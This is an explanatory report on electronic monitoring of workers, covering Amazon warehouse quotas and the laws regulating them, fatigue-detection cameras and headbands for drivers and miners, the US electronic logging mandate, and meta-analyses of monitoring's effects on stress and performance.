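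Amazon lost on data minimisation because the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, and Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for purposes as varied as reassigning, advising and appraising staff. The court called this serious negligence, given how much data was involved. The €15 million fine also covered findings about temporary workers and video cameras, which Amazon had not contested.

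The court declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice, which could have settled the question across the EU. Courts in other member states may therefore judge the same indicators differently. In France, a supervisor may lawfully see a flag for Inès's blocked aisle while she is waiting, but Amazon needs a specific reason to keep that flag for weeks with all her other data.

### Injury records and workers' accounts

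The Conseil d'État did not have to decide whether scanners make warehouses more dangerous, and the evidence is less direct than either side of the debate tends to suggest. The most reliable figures come from the injury records that American employers must file with the federal safety agency. Inland Empire Labor and Community Center's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026), a University of California brief, cites an analysis of these records that found injury rates at Amazon's warehouses were nearly double the industry average. It also cites research that found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses for five years in a row.

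These comparisons do not isolate the effect of monitoring, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, delivery deadlines and staff experience, and companies may differ in how thoroughly they record injuries. Comparing Amazon's robotic warehouses with its other sites is even less informative about scanners, because Amazon tracks productivity at both. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran found that the robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but about 77% more of the less severe kind. Robots may spare workers some dangerous tasks while leaving them with faster and more repetitive ones.

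The best evidence on pace itself comes from internal Amazon documents, which the Democratic staff of the US Senate's labour committee obtained for *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024). Early in the pandemic, Amazon temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being too slow. In a study called Project Soteria, an internal team linked this pause to fewer injuries and recommended making it permanent, but managers refused. Amazon replied that a second team had found the analysis invalid.

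Project Soteria is more informative than a comparison between companies because it examined a change in how Amazon used its speed data. But the pandemic also changed many other things, including order volumes and who came to work, so the study cannot show how much of the fall in injuries was due to the pause. A better test would suspend speed-related discipline at randomly chosen warehouses and compare their injury records with those of other warehouses.

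In 2018 the British campaign group Organise reported that 74% of the 241 Amazon warehouse workers it surveyed avoided using the toilet for fear of missing their targets. People with complaints are more likely to answer a campaign group's survey, so the 74% probably overstates how common this was. But the survey does identify a way targets can affect workers that injury records do not capture.

Turnover is even harder to attribute to monitoring. Jodi Kantor, Karen Weise and Grace Ashford reported in *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) that Amazon was losing and replacing hourly staff at about 150% a year even before the pandemic. Hard physical work and seasonal hiring would raise turnover in any warehouse. The Inland Empire brief quotes a former Amazon worker, Luis, who felt unable to take breaks or ask for help with heavy items, and quit because he "just couldn't deal with being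 [treated like] a robot". His account shows how monitoring can lead someone to quit, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Regulating the quota instead of the data

American states have mostly regulated productivity targets rather than the scanners used to track them. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, was the first such law, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act followed in June 2023. Both cover employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. The table draws on the *AB 701 Legislative Report* from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From 'Unreasonable Quotas' Goes Into Effect* (2023), Fisher Phillips' *Weakened Warehouse Worker Protection Act Still Packs Punch* (2023) and Newsday.

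| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of quotas | When a worker is hired | When a worker is hired, and within two business days of a change |
| What a quota may not prevent | Meal and rest breaks, toilet use including the walk, and compliance with safety rules | Breaks for meals and the toilet |
| Speed data a worker can request | Her own for the past 90 days | Her own for the past 90 days, and combined data for similar workers |
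| Deadline for the employer | 30 days according to the state, 21 according to the law firm Fisher Phillips | 14 days |

New York's combined data are a useful addition because they help a worker find out whether a target is hard for everybody or only for her. New York also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a request or complaint, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York State Delays, Amends Warehouse Worker Protection Act* (2023). The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason. New York workers cannot sue under the law themselves.

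Suppose Inès works in California and has a quota of 170 items an hour, or 1,190 for seven hours. She stored 1,167 items, missing the quota by 2%, but would have stored 1,191 and just met it without her toilet break. Her employer could blame the pallet, but a quota that she can meet only by staying away from the toilet looks like the kind that the toilet rule forbids.

She would need data to make this argument, but the American laws conflict with the French approach on how long to keep it. Morgan Lewis notes that New York employers must keep records for three years to answer workers' requests. A company that deleted everything after seven days, as Amazon offered to do in France, could not give a Californian her data from the past 90 days. Weekly totals would partly solve the problem, but they would not show that Inès lost 14 minutes to a pallet. An employer could instead keep detailed records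 only of the gaps it has questioned, along with the worker's explanations. Neither state requires employers to start measuring speed, at least on Fisher Phillips' reading of the New York law.

### What enforcement has achieved

California's Labor Commissioner received 168 reports of violations in the first year. The reports more often alleged that quotas interfered with safety rules (93) or toilet use (87) than that employers had failed to describe the quotas (68). The office wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers to ask for their quotas, got answers from 361, and sent investigators to 654 by late December 2022.

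The largest publicised case concerned missing notices, which are easier to prove than an excessive pace. In 2024 the commissioner cited Amazon for $5,901,700 over two warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million*, 2024). Athrappully (2024) reports that investigators counted 59,017 violations in under five months, at $100 each. Nearly 3,000 workers were affected, so this averages about 20 violations per worker, or one a week. The total penalty depends on how officials count violations, as it does with California's $500 penalty for emotion recognition.

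One of the workers, Carrie Stone, said her manager had written her up for missing a target by 1%. "I didn't even know what the target was for the day," she said at a press conference quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *California hits Amazon with fines under warehouse worker law* (2024).

Amazon responded that it has no fixed quotas. In KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, a spokesperson said the company evaluates workers over a long period against the whole site's performance, and that they can check their own results at any time. The commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was about. Her argument is persuasive because a relative target is harder to plan around than a fixed one. If a company warned the slowest 5% of 3,000 workers, 150 people would get a warning however fast everybody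 worked, and none of them could know in advance what speed would be enough. Amazon appealed and was awaiting a hearing when KQED published its report.

Some employers have also changed their practices under the law without contesting it. By June 2024 the commissioner had cited four other employers, including the food distributor Sysco and the discount chain Dollar General (Kuang, 2024). García-Brower estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices because of the law and her office's investigations. A notice gives a worker a quota to compare with her own data, though it does not slow the work down.

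New York has produced fewer results so far. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that Amazon workers there won a state investigation of their warehouse after injuries, though their complaint was about safety laws in general. The state has since added an injury reduction programme to the rules on quotas in New York State Senate's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act*. Under the current text, employers must address physical hazards as well as disclose the pace of work.

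## Cameras and fatigue sensors for drivers and miners

Fatigue monitoring has a better safety case than most workplace sensing, because a driver who falls asleep can kill somebody within seconds. Drivers are also poor judges of when they are about to fall asleep, whereas an employer can ask people whether they feel stressed. At the Bulga open-cut mine in New South Wales, a dump truck driver became unresponsive while slowing down behind another truck and hit it at 41 km/h. Investigators thought he might have had a microsleep (a few seconds of involuntary sleep) or a medical episode, and recommended real-time fatigue monitoring, according to NSW Resources' *Investigation report Bulga open cut dump truck collision*.

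### How the sensors detect fatigue and distraction

A typical camera sits on the dashboard and lights the driver's face with infrared, so it also works at night. Software finds the eyelids, pupils and head in each frame. One common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of eye closure:

PERCLOS = frames with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ frames in which the eyes are visible

A driver who blinks 15 times a minute, for a fifth of a second each time, has their eyes closed about 5% of the time. As the driver tires, blinks slow and the percentage rises. But over a minute, a single 1.5-second closure adds only 2.5 percentage points, even though a truck at 100 km/h travels 42 metres while the driver's eyes are shut. Cameras therefore also measure how long each closure lasts.

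To detect distraction, the software estimates where the driver is looking from head angle and pupil position, and measures how long the driver looks away from the road. It can detect phone use by recognising a phone in the driver's hand, or infer it from repeated glances towards the lap. Detection can fail because some sunglasses block the infrared light, and the software can mistake looking down at a delivery sheet for nodding off.

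Headbands measure the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Software analyses the frequencies in the signal, which change as a person gets drowsy. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a 2024 case study from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a headband that rates alertness from 1 to 5, where 5 means asleep. At level 4, the driver gets a last chance to take a break. If the level stays at 4 for two minutes, the device alerts the employer. The display leaves out level 5 because the maker assumes that no user will reach it. Wenco's *EU OSHA Case Study* (2025) confirms that the headband is SmartCap, which Wenco sells.

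### Do fatigue alarms work?

Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) claims that the company's Guardian camera reduces fatigue events by more than 90%. The figure comes from a study that Seeing Machines funded at Monash University, using data from 342 trucks at one Australian haulage company. One of the researchers joined Seeing Machines as a senior scientist in 2014.

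The study had three phases. In the first, the cameras recorded drivers without alerting anybody. In the second, Guardian sounded an alarm and shook the seat when it detected a fatigue event. Throughout the study, staff at Seeing Machines checked a three-second video of each event to confirm it was real. In the third phase, they also told the haulage company about confirmed events, so it could call the driver and suggest a break, or send a replacement.

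Adjusted for hours driven, fatigue events fell 66% with the alarm alone and 94% when the company was also involved. The advertised figure therefore depends on someone at the company responding.

The study had no comparison fleet, so other changes could explain part of the fall, such as the company's improvements to its fatigue management or the extra time drivers had to adapt by the third phase. Only 16 trucks supplied data for the first phase, but the results for those trucks alone were similar. The study counted events such as long eye closures, not crashes. Because the alarm sounds only after an event has begun, most of the reduction must come from what drivers did afterwards, such as resting or sleeping more before their next shift.

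A randomised trial of fleet drivers, summarised in NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), gives better evidence that alarms help. NRMA is an Australian motoring organisation that also sells driver training. Compared with no alarm, Guardian's alarms reduced fatigue events by 55% and hard braking by 48%. The fall in hard braking matters because drivers could not have caused it just by hiding their eyes from the camera. Another eye-tracking system, Optalert, reduced critical drowsiness events by more than half, and its users chose to nap more often. NRMA doesn't give the number of drivers, so it's hard to tell how precise these figures are.

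The same research programme found that other systems were much less reliable. On a test track, Subaru's built-in camera detected only about 10% of severe driving impairment and had a false alarm rate of 33%. A steering wheel that measured heart rate lost so much data that it never gave a fatigue alarm. By contrast, failing a three-minute reaction test before a drive was associated with up to 24 more near-crashes during it. An employer could use such a test without filming anybody, but it cannot detect whether a driver becomes tired later.

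### Warning lights and coaching

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, tested whether drivers improve more when a supervisor coaches them. They fitted cameras to 315 vehicles at 20 sites run by a trucking company and an oil and gas services company. During one period, drivers at the intervention sites had only a silent light that flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. During another, they also watched clips of their own risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them in private. Drivers at the control sites received neither the light nor the coaching.

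The researchers randomly chose one clip per vehicle per day and counted those showing seriously risky driving, such as texting. Relative to the control sites, coaching with the light reduced the odds of such a clip by 48% (95% confidence interval 18% to 67%). The estimated reduction for the light alone was 14%, but the interval ran from a 49% reduction to a 43% increase, so the study doesn't establish whether the light alone helped.

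The benefit of coaching lasted after the coaching stopped. In a follow-up period of about three months without lights or coaching, the odds were 73% lower than at the control sites, after adjusting for each group's starting level. The study did not randomise the trucking company's sites, so differences between them may have affected the results. The researchers discarded 16% of clips because something blocked the camera's view.

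With the light alone, risky driving declined, but not by significantly more than it did at the control sites. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which ran the study, simplifies this to "no decline" in its advice to employers, *In-vehicle Monitoring Systems*.

A study without a control group supports the same conclusion. According to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020), a vendor put monitoring devices in oilfield workers' pickups without the workers' knowledge. After the workers learned of the devices and received coaching, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. The secret baseline showed how they drove when they didn't know they were being watched, but it meant monitoring them without consent. Because disclosure and coaching came together, the study can't separate their effects. Jeffrey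 Hickman, a researcher quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, warned that companies that simply installed the recorder would not get the results he had reported for another coaching programme.

### The claim that headbands cut accidents to almost zero

Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports, without giving a source, that an Australian mining company found that brain-wave headbands helped reduce fatigue-related accidents "to almost zero". The closest match is in the EU-OSHA case study, which describes a mining operation that made SmartCap compulsory for the drivers of 83 haul trucks in 2012. Alarms went to a central control room, whose staff could intervene.

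The case study, however, reports a fall in "fatigue incidents", not accidents. An incident could be a microsleep or an alarm that harmed nobody. The study also gives no counts from before or after the change, no time period and no comparison with another mine.

The claim probably came from the vendor, although EU-OSHA doesn't identify who supplied it. The case study is mainly about the headband's developer, and according to its general introduction, studies of developers include little information from the companies using the products. Wenco now promotes the case study as recognition by EU-OSHA, even though its disclaimer attributes the contents to the authors alone.

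The operation may have been Coal & Allied's Hunter Valley mine, though this is unconfirmed. The United States Mine Rescue Association's *Mine Safety Training Videos* describes how the company introduced SmartCaps after a 2011 incident between a haul truck and a grader at the mine. The headbands were one of several "sweeping changes", so it is hard to credit them with the whole improvement. An unusually bad year also tends to be followed by a better one, even if the mine changes nothing. If a mine averages two fatigue accidents a year and they occur independently, it has about a 14% chance of having none in any given year.

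In *Empowering Miners to Eliminate Fatigue*, SmartCap's own staff warn that any vendor reporting a dramatic improvement within days or weeks is probably being misleading or selective (Bongers and Fisher, 2016). They argue that most of the benefit comes from changes in behaviour and medical treatment, which take time. Headbands may well prevent accidents, but the mining claim is not good evidence of how many.

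### What does the employer need to see?

An alert gives a driver the chance to stop. A record lets the employer act later, whether by changing a roster or dismissing someone. The studies compare alerts with different kinds of employer involvement:

| Study | Alert to the driver | Alert plus employer involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian study promoted by Seeing Machines | 66% fewer fatigue events | 94% fewer, with live calls from the company |
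| Randomised Guardian trial reported by NRMA | 55% fewer fatigue events | No separate result |
| Bell and colleagues | No clear effect on risky driving | 48% lower odds, with private coaching |

A loud alarm when a driver's eyes close seems to produce much of the benefit by itself, while a silent light after hard braking may have little effect. Involving the employer appears to help further in both cases. The employer needed only to learn of a verified event while the driver was still on the road, or to have a few recent clips to discuss. None of these studies tested whether permanent scores, bonuses or dismissals make driving safer.

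False alarms also matter less if only the driver receives them. Guardian sounds its alarm even for events that the reviewers later reject, which may annoy a driver who was only looking at his lap, but the haulage company heard only about events that a person had verified. An employer that added every raw alarm to a driver's record would include the false ones.

Miners summarise their main fear as "You're tired, you're fired", according to Bongers and Fisher. The fear is reasonable because alarms tend to come from a small group. EU-OSHA reports that 4% to 7% of a workforce typically account for 75% of risk events, which would be 8 to 14 people at a mine with 200 workers. Some may have sleep apnoea, a treatable condition that disrupts breathing during sleep. A mine could use the data to arrange treatment for them or to dismiss them. If workers expect dismissal, they have a reason to wear the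 headband incorrectly, which would make the mine less safe.

Queensland's coal mines must get a majority of workers to agree before introducing this kind of fatigue assessment. In a talk included in QMIHSC's *2019 Conference Presentations* (2019), Bongers called the state's coal mines the "one glaring exception" to worldwide adoption and attributed this to the consent rule. In their paper, though, Bongers and Fisher suggest that having to consult workers may bring safety benefits sooner. They advise managers to put any promise about discipline in writing.

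Employers can also learn a lot from data without names. *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers* used Guardian data from more than 140,000 shifts at four companies. Of the 2,290 fatigue events, 63% occurred between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and shifts starting in the afternoon or evening had higher fatigue rates than those starting in the morning. A company could respond by changing its rosters without identifying the tired drivers.

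The same data can be used for purposes that have little to do with safety. Wenco advertises that mines can match operators' alertness with machine productivity and downtime. This could show whether tired operators damage machines, but mines could also use a safety device to measure performance. Most drivers consulted for *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2020), research for Australia's heavy vehicle regulator (NHVR), preferred technology that identifies unsafe events over continuous surveillance.

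### The electronic logging mandate

Monitoring can also reduce one dangerous behaviour while increasing another. Since 18 December 2017, US law has required most lorry drivers to record their hours with an electronic logging device, which is much harder to falsify than a paper logbook but does not measure tiredness. The government had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

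The start date created a natural experiment, because many large companies had installed the devices years earlier. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared a control group of eight of these companies with smaller companies that had probably waited for the deadline. If the small companies' records changed more than the large companies', the mandate was a likely cause. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

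After the electronic logging device (ELD) mandate, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the driving-hour rules but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, reports that the most serious breaches of the hour limits across the industry fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% under strict enforcement.

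According to the university's summary, crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen. The study is therefore better evidence that the mandate failed to deliver the expected safety gain than that it made the roads more dangerous, although Scientific American describes monitored drivers as "more likely to crash".

Scott and colleagues explain this as "offense displacement", a criminology term for replacing a monitored offence with an unmonitored one. FreightWaves explains that drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and that many earn money by the mile. Suppose Joe has to drive 600 miles and expects to spend four hours loading. That leaves ten hours, so he can average 60 miles an hour. If loading takes five hours, he must average almost 67 to finish on time. With a paper log, he could have hidden the extra hour. Andrew Balthrop, one of the researchers,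 told Heavy Duty Trucking that the increase in unsafe driving suggested that drivers were "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window".

Other explanations are possible. Eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of owner-drivers, who might have responded differently to a rise in demand for freight. Roadside violations also depend on which trucks inspectors stop and what they check. But if the original explanation is right, paying drivers for the time they wait to load would address the cause of the rushing, and a stricter logging device would not.

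The mandate may also have made other monitoring easier. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that the mandate became the "backbone for corporate surveillance", because companies that had to buy the devices could add further tracking to them.

### Cameras in Amazon delivery vans

Amazon combines safety cameras with the kind of time pressure that may have led lorry drivers to speed. Contractors called Delivery Service Partners deliver most of its parcels and employ the drivers. In the *Class Action Complaint and Jury Demand* (2023), the Colorado drivers Leah Cross, Marco Granger-Rivera and Ryan Schilling give their account of how the cameras work. Amazon disputes that it is responsible for their working conditions, and no court has decided whether their account is true.

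The drivers say the cameras monitor their faces for behavior such as yawning or looking at a phone. Other cameras check how long a van waits at stop signs, its position in the lane and its distance from other vehicles. A scorecard combines driving data with delivery rates, and late or undelivered parcels also count against the driver.

At Schilling's contractor, the ten best drivers received a weekly bonus of $100 based on delivery rates and driving scores. Schilling had 170 to 200 stops a day, and a ten-minute break could put him up to five stops behind, so the bonus rewarded skipping breaks as well as driving carefully. Granger-Rivera alleges that supervisors threatened to audit and dismiss drivers who missed delivery goals or took too long between stops. Managers also allegedly told drivers to urinate or defecate out of the cameras' view.

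The complaint is mainly about pace and breaks and doesn't cover how a driver could contest a false camera alert. The contracting arrangement would tend to complicate any appeal, because Amazon sets the standards and receives the data but the contractor manages the driver. A driver wrongly accused of using a phone would need to see the clip, and the reviewer would need the power to correct the score.

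### The Colorado lawsuit

The drivers sued Amazon in May 2023, seeking to represent other delivery drivers in Colorado. They claim Amazon's delivery targets denied them the paid rest breaks required by state law. They also claim sex discrimination, because lack of access to toilets is worse for people who can't easily urinate in a bottle. They do not ask the court to ban the cameras, so Amazon may be able to keep using them even if the drivers win.

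Public Justice, a legal organisation that represents the drivers, says Amazon claims to have a relationship only with the contractors, not with the drivers. The drivers argue that the monitoring is evidence against this, because a company that sets their routes and watches their faces controls them as an employer would. Detailed surveillance may therefore weaken a company's claim that someone else controls the workers.

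Amazon also tried to move the dispute to arbitration, citing the drivers' agreements with the contractors. On 30 September 2024, a federal court largely refused. It held that Amazon could invoke the agreements, but that the drivers were exempt from the Federal Arbitration Act as transportation workers. Most of their wage claims could therefore stay in court. The court left the discrimination claim and the question of a class action for later.

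The court then paused the case to await a US Supreme Court decision. In June 2026, both sides asked the judge to let the case proceed to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial (Konieczny, 2026, *Amazon, Colo. Delivery Drivers Say Wage Suit Can Resume*). Discovery could show how Amazon uses the camera data and what part the scores play in decisions about drivers.

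## What monitoring does to performance and stress: the pooled studies

Fatigue alarms target one danger, but many employers monitor workers to get more or better work out of them. Two research teams have pooled decades of studies on whether this works. Neither found an overall improvement in performance, and both found slightly more stress among monitored workers. Most of the studies took place in call centres and laboratories, so they provide only indirect evidence about wristbands and badges.

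### How a meta-analysis works

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Researchers search for every study that meets their criteria, convert each result to a common scale (here a correlation) and average them, giving more weight to more precise studies. Suppose a study of 400 workers finds a correlation of 0.05 between monitoring and stress, and a study of 100 finds 0.20. The simple average is 0.125, but weighting by size gives 0.08. Both teams also assumed that the true effect differs between settings, so they estimated both its average and how widely it varies.

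Pooling studies reduces the role of chance but can't correct flaws in the original research. Morris (2023) points out that the analyst is usually far removed from the data, and that researchers have often reported results incompletely. Studies that find no effect may also stay unpublished, which would make the average effect look too large.

### The average results

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 63 studies, selected from 9,617 search results, with 70 independent samples and 233 effect sizes. Some studies compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, and others asked workers how much their employer monitored them. The last column of the table shows the range that would contain the true effects in about 95% of settings if those effects followed a bell curve, based on the team's estimate of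 how much they vary.

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring (95% confidence interval) | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.37 to 0.17 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | −0.24 to 0.46 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | −0.21 to 0.19 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | −0.22 to 0.40 |

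Counterproductive behaviour means breaking an organisation's rules or working against its aims, for example by wasting its resources or humiliating a colleague. The team found no sign that unpublished studies had distorted the averages.

The researchers had predicted that monitoring would improve performance, so they were not looking for this result. It also differs from that of Carroll (2006), an earlier meta-analysis of monitoring as a form of feedback, which found a positive correlation with performance.

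Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and they found that monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

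The team's earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. Surveillance had a correlation of 0.19 with stress and 0.05 with overall performance, though the confidence interval for performance included zero. It had a small, statistically significant positive correlation with performance on assigned tasks (0.11), but not with helpful behaviour beyond those tasks (−0.01). The published paper, which included more samples, reached a less favourable conclusion about performance.

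Ravid's stress figure is higher than Siegel's partly because Ravid's team corrected for imprecise questionnaires. That correction only raised the figure from 0.17 to 0.19, so the choice of studies probably explains more of the gap. Both teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement on performance is weaker evidence than agreement between two sets of entirely new studies would be.

### What a small average can hide

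Squaring the correlation of 0.11 gives 0.012, so monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. Workload, managers, illness and family life could help account for the rest.

A correlation this small can still matter in a large workforce. For two groups of equal size, one monitored and one not, a correlation r corresponds to a gap between their averages of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

where d is measured in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.11 gives a gap of about 0.22. Suppose that 10% of unmonitored workers are severely stressed and that stress follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. About 14.5% of the monitored workers would then be severely stressed. If monitoring caused the whole difference, introducing it in a company of 1,000 people would raise the number who are severely stressed from 100 to about 145.

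The average also doesn't show which workers are more stressed. A rise of 2.2 standard deviations for one worker in ten, with no change for the rest, would produce the same average gap of 0.22. In a company of 1,000, that would be a serious problem for 100 people, and a survey of average stress might barely show it.

Results also vary between workplaces. Given an average correlation of −0.01 and the spread that Siegel's team estimated, monitoring would correlate positively with performance in about 46% of settings, and the correlation would exceed 0.1 in about 14%. An employer therefore can't infer from the average that its own system has no effect.

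Opposing effects can even cancel out within one person. *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (König, 2024), a review of several streams of research, offers this as a possible explanation for the small averages. Rosa, the call-centre worker, might take three more calls a day because she cuts her breaks short when her supervisor can see them. If she also resents the monitoring and works more slowly, she might lose those three calls again, leaving her with the same output as before and a worse working day.

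### Does monitoring cause the stress?

In Siegel's meta-analysis, monitoring correlated with stress at 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. The team concluded that laboratories probably underestimate the effect. This is plausible, because the laboratory tasks had little in common with a job, and nobody's salary depended on the result. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made paper aeroplanes.

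But almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, whereas all but three of the field studies compared existing groups or looked for correlations. The studies best suited to showing cause therefore found no effect on stress, and most of those that linked monitoring to stress can't show that monitoring caused it. Simple, repetitive jobs are the easiest to monitor and may be stressful anyway, so the jobs themselves could explain the link. In the Illinois wellness trial, a similar difference between groups made an ineffective programme look useful until the researchers assigned people to it at random.

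Most of the studies relied on workers' own reports of stress, and many field studies also relied on their reports of monitoring. A worker who is stressed for other reasons may be more likely to notice the cameras, which would create a correlation between monitoring and stress even if the cameras had no effect on her.

In a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, people who felt that their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy, according to Scientific American. The survey is much larger than most studies in the field, but it too can't show whether surveillance causes stress or stressed people feel more watched.

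Reverse causation is also possible for misconduct. An employer that catches staff stealing may install cameras, and a later study would find more misconduct where there is more monitoring. Only one of the 11 samples on counterproductive behaviour came from a laboratory.

A convincing test would introduce monitoring at randomly chosen sites of a real company and track stress, sick leave and resignations for a year or more. König's review also calls for more studies that follow people over time. Without them, it is hard to assess Siegel's argument that small effects could seriously harm people whose employers monitor them for years.

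Siegel's participants averaged under 29 years old, many were students or clerical workers, and half the studies dated from 2009 or earlier, which also limits the conclusions. Ravid's team found few studies of monitoring that targets people's thoughts, feelings or physiology. The finding that monitoring goes with stress "whatever the form" therefore rests on little evidence about devices such as Ana's wristband.

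### Performance targets and feedback

Siegel's team also tested whether the results depend on how employers use monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 with performance targets and −0.08 without them. Targets made no clear difference to how monitoring correlated with stress or performance. But the −0.25 figure comes from only two samples totaling 120 people, so one unusual workplace could have produced it.

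The results for feedback look more dramatic:

| Outcome | Correlation with feedback | Correlation without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

These figures seem to show that feedback from a monitoring system is bad for workers. That would be surprising, since managers usually see feedback as a way to help people improve. Siegel's team suggests that the feedback may have been of an unhelpful kind, such as a running count of work already done.

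The type of study may be a better explanation. All 11 stress samples without feedback came from laboratories, compared with one of the four with feedback. For job satisfaction, every sample without feedback came from a laboratory and every sample with it came from the field. Because the comparison is mostly between laboratories and workplaces, it can't isolate the effect of feedback and is a poor reason for an employer to stop showing workers their own data.

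### Where monitoring has improved work

Monitoring seems most likely to work when the employer wants one specific behaviour and can measure it directly. Siegel's team excluded studies of electronic hand-washing monitors in hospitals because washing hands is a single, well-defined act, while most jobs have many parts. The exclusion makes the remaining studies easier to compare, but it leaves out a use of monitoring that might have had better results.

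The team did include a field experiment by Gosnell and colleagues on how much fuel airline captains used. The captains used less fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. Fuel use is easy to measure, and saving fuel is close to what the airline wants.

Jensen, Lyons and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya, reported in *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work*. They made the monitors' activity more visible without changing the monitoring technology or the workers' pay contracts. Performance improved on parts of the task that the contracts did not directly reward. This suggests that workers respond to signs that somebody is checking the data as well as to the data collection itself, though the study didn't compare monitoring with no monitoring.

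Monitoring can improve the behaviour it measures but make other behaviour worse. Siegel's team cites a 2002 study by Stanton and Julian in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest. Lorry drivers may have done something similar. Electronic logs reduced breaches of the hours limits, but unsafe driving increased.

König told Scientific American that workers might briefly do better under monitoring but tend to return to their usual routines. His review cites growing evidence that even police body cameras don't significantly change how officers or the public behave in the long term.

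### The Upwork experiment

In *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, Kala and Lyons (2025) tested whether the reason managers give for monitoring affects how people work. They hired freelancers through an online labour market. According to Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success*, the market was Upwork and the study included 434 workers.

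A plan in the AEA RCT Registry, apparently for the same experiment, describes an eight-hour data-entry job. For the first two hours, software took screenshots and sent a summary of each worker's activity every ten minutes. The researchers then split the workers at the median number of cells filled in correctly, and randomly assigned the faster and slower workers to different conditions for the remaining six hours.

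Everyone learned how well they had done. Some were told that their performance was the reason they had to keep the software on or could switch it off, while others were given the same instruction without a reason.

| Workers | Reason given | No reason given | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Must keep the software on | Must keep it on, and output about 17% lower than in the comparison group | May switch it off |
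| Faster | May switch the software off | May switch it off, and output about 17% lower than in the comparison group | Must keep it on |

On average, monitoring had no significant effect on performance. Scientific American rounds the fall in the faster workers' output to "nearly 20 percent" and suggests that the software therefore had some benefits. But it also reports that output did not fall when workers heard that they had earned the freedom to switch the software off, as it should have if the software itself had kept them working. The slower workers' output fell when monitoring continued without a reason, which also counts against this explanation.

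Freelancers may have had a particular reason to worry about an unexplained change. According to BuzzFeed News' *Upwork Freelancers Who Want Guaranteed Pay Have To Opt In*, the platform guaranteed payment only to those who agreed to use its tracker, which counts keystrokes and takes screenshots. A worker who could suddenly switch it off might have wondered whether the client still intended to pay, and being told that she had done well could have reassured her. This is only a possible reason for the result, but if it is correct, the experiment is less relevant to salaried staff.

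The six groups averaged about 72 people, so the 17% figures are not very precise, and six hours is too short to show how people adapt. Elizabeth Lyons, one of the researchers, told Clark that companies would probably do better to invest in managers than in monitoring technology. The experiment didn't test better managers, but it does support the narrower and much cheaper step of telling workers why a decision about monitoring applies to them.

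### Transparency, purpose and participation

In Ravid's earlier version, telling workers more about the monitoring correlated at 0.38 with their satisfaction and 0.22 with their sense of fairness. Giving them more control over when and how it happened correlated at 0.26 with fairness. More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17) and, in six samples, worse performance (−0.22).

These effects are larger than most effects of monitoring itself, so explaining the system openly seems worthwhile. But only two studies had tested whether transparency affects stress, too few to pool. Workers may think a system is fairer once they understand it and still find it stressful.

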